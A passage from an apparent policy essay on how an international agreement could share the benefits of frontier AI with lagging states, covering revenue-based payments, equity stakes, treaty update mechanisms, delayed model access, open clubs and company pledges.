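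But in a single package, a dispute over inspecting data centres could hold up a grant for training teachers. It would make more sense to match the conditions to the danger of what is being shared. Money and training need ordinary accounting, hosted access to a powerful model needs monitoring, and a transfer of weights needs serious security. Lagging states risk accepting the safety rules first and never receiving the money. They could reduce that risk by carrying out each part of their commitment only when the corresponding payment or access arrived.

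The timing of payment raises a similar problem. Royalties under the Nagoya Protocol come late, if at all, while developed states must pay into the high-seas fund before anyone has sold a product. Payments set as a percentage of AI revenue would also start immediately, and would grow if the industry grew.

Taking shares in AI companies would be another way to collect money before they make a profit. *Sharing the AI Windfall* mentions access to AI investment funds as a possible benefit. According to 吕, some investors were considering a value of about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic in early November. At that price, 0.1% of the company would be worth $1.5 billion, or about 22 years of payments at 0.1% of its third-quarter revenue. However, investors had previously expected about $2 trillion, so the expected value had already fallen by a quarter. Governments that owned shares might also become less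 willing to regulate the company.

### Can a treaty keep up with the models?

When Belfield wrote in September 2024, GPT-5 and Claude 4 were the next generation of models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 five months later. By contrast, the parties to the biodiversity convention began formal work on sequence data in 2016 and may not settle the payment rules until 2028. According to Carbon Brief, their Cali conference ran so long that too few countries remained to take decisions, and they had to finish in Rome months later.

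A treaty that promised access to a named model would be out of date before it came into force, but much of an AI agreement wouldn't need to name one. Payments, for example, could be set as a share of revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, so a payment of 0.1% would have risen from $1.4 million to $17 million without renegotiation. The flu companies' yearly payment, by contrast, is a fixed sum that negotiators based on costs in 2010.

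Access rules can update in the same way. A contract could grant access to any model that the developer has sold to the public for at least six months. The right would extend automatically to newer models, and the delay would give defenders some time to learn what each model can do. This access could still lose value if progress sped up. Anthropic told investors that AI may soon help compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one, although no existing model had reached that point. A six-month-old model would then be as far behind as a year-old model was at the earlier pace.

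Negotiators could instead define the delay by performance, for example by requiring access to a model whose score on an agreed test is within a set margin of the best. But developers could train for the test, and governments would argue about which test to use.

Members would still have to change some numbers themselves. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, parties that can't reach consensus can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. The change binds all parties without a new round of ratification, but adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment. An AI treaty could let its members vote to move the payment rate between, say, 0.1% and 0.5%, but require a new agreement to cover a different kind of company. Governments would probably accept this only if the treaty tightly limited what members could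 change by vote.

Belfield describes a related approach in which national law requires extra scrutiny above a certain amount of training computation, and regulators are supposed to raise the threshold over time. A 2023 US executive order used such a threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Rules that are easy to change can also be easy to abolish, which is one reason to put the basic duties in a treaty.

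A treaty could require 90 days' notice before anyone cuts off a hospital or a ministry, or guarantee an older model as a replacement. But the United States would almost certainly want an exception for national security. With that exception, these rules would not have helped Anthropic's customers in June 2026, when a national security order cut off their access to two models within days of release. A slow treaty could govern payments and minimum terms of access fairly well, but somebody would still have to decide quickly whether a particular model was safe to share.

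### Smaller clubs and company promises

A club could start sooner than a universal treaty because fewer governments have to agree. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI together with companies, and thinks this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving it to one country or to large technology companies. Access to chips would give others a reason to join and accept the club's rules. The plan also puts the United States at the centre, which makes its participation more likely than in a UN treaty.

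The case against clubs is that they suit countries with something to offer. A club would welcome the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates but might never invite Malawi. Members would also depend on the leading state. China could respond with a club of its own, which would make it harder for smaller countries to hedge between the two powers.

An open club would be a reasonable compromise. Any country that met published safety conditions could join under the same contract, and poor members would pay nothing. The leading country would lose the power to reward its friends, so it might agree only under pressure from allies who wanted open membership.

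Company promises are faster still, because no parliament has to approve them, and they can be large. The $2 billion that Anthropic recorded for matching employees' donations in one quarter is more than 100 times what it would have owed at the Cali revenue rate. But matching donations go to the causes employees choose, so a health ministry can't budget for them. Companies also change their commitments, as OpenAI did with its cap on investors' returns.

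It would be better for developers to sign enforceable contracts with an international body while they are still unsure how much they will earn. The flu framework shows that companies will sign such contracts without a treaty behind them. The United States wouldn't need to ratify anything, but it could still block access to the models with an export order, so a lagging state should probably rely more on a developer's promise of money or training than on its promise of a model.
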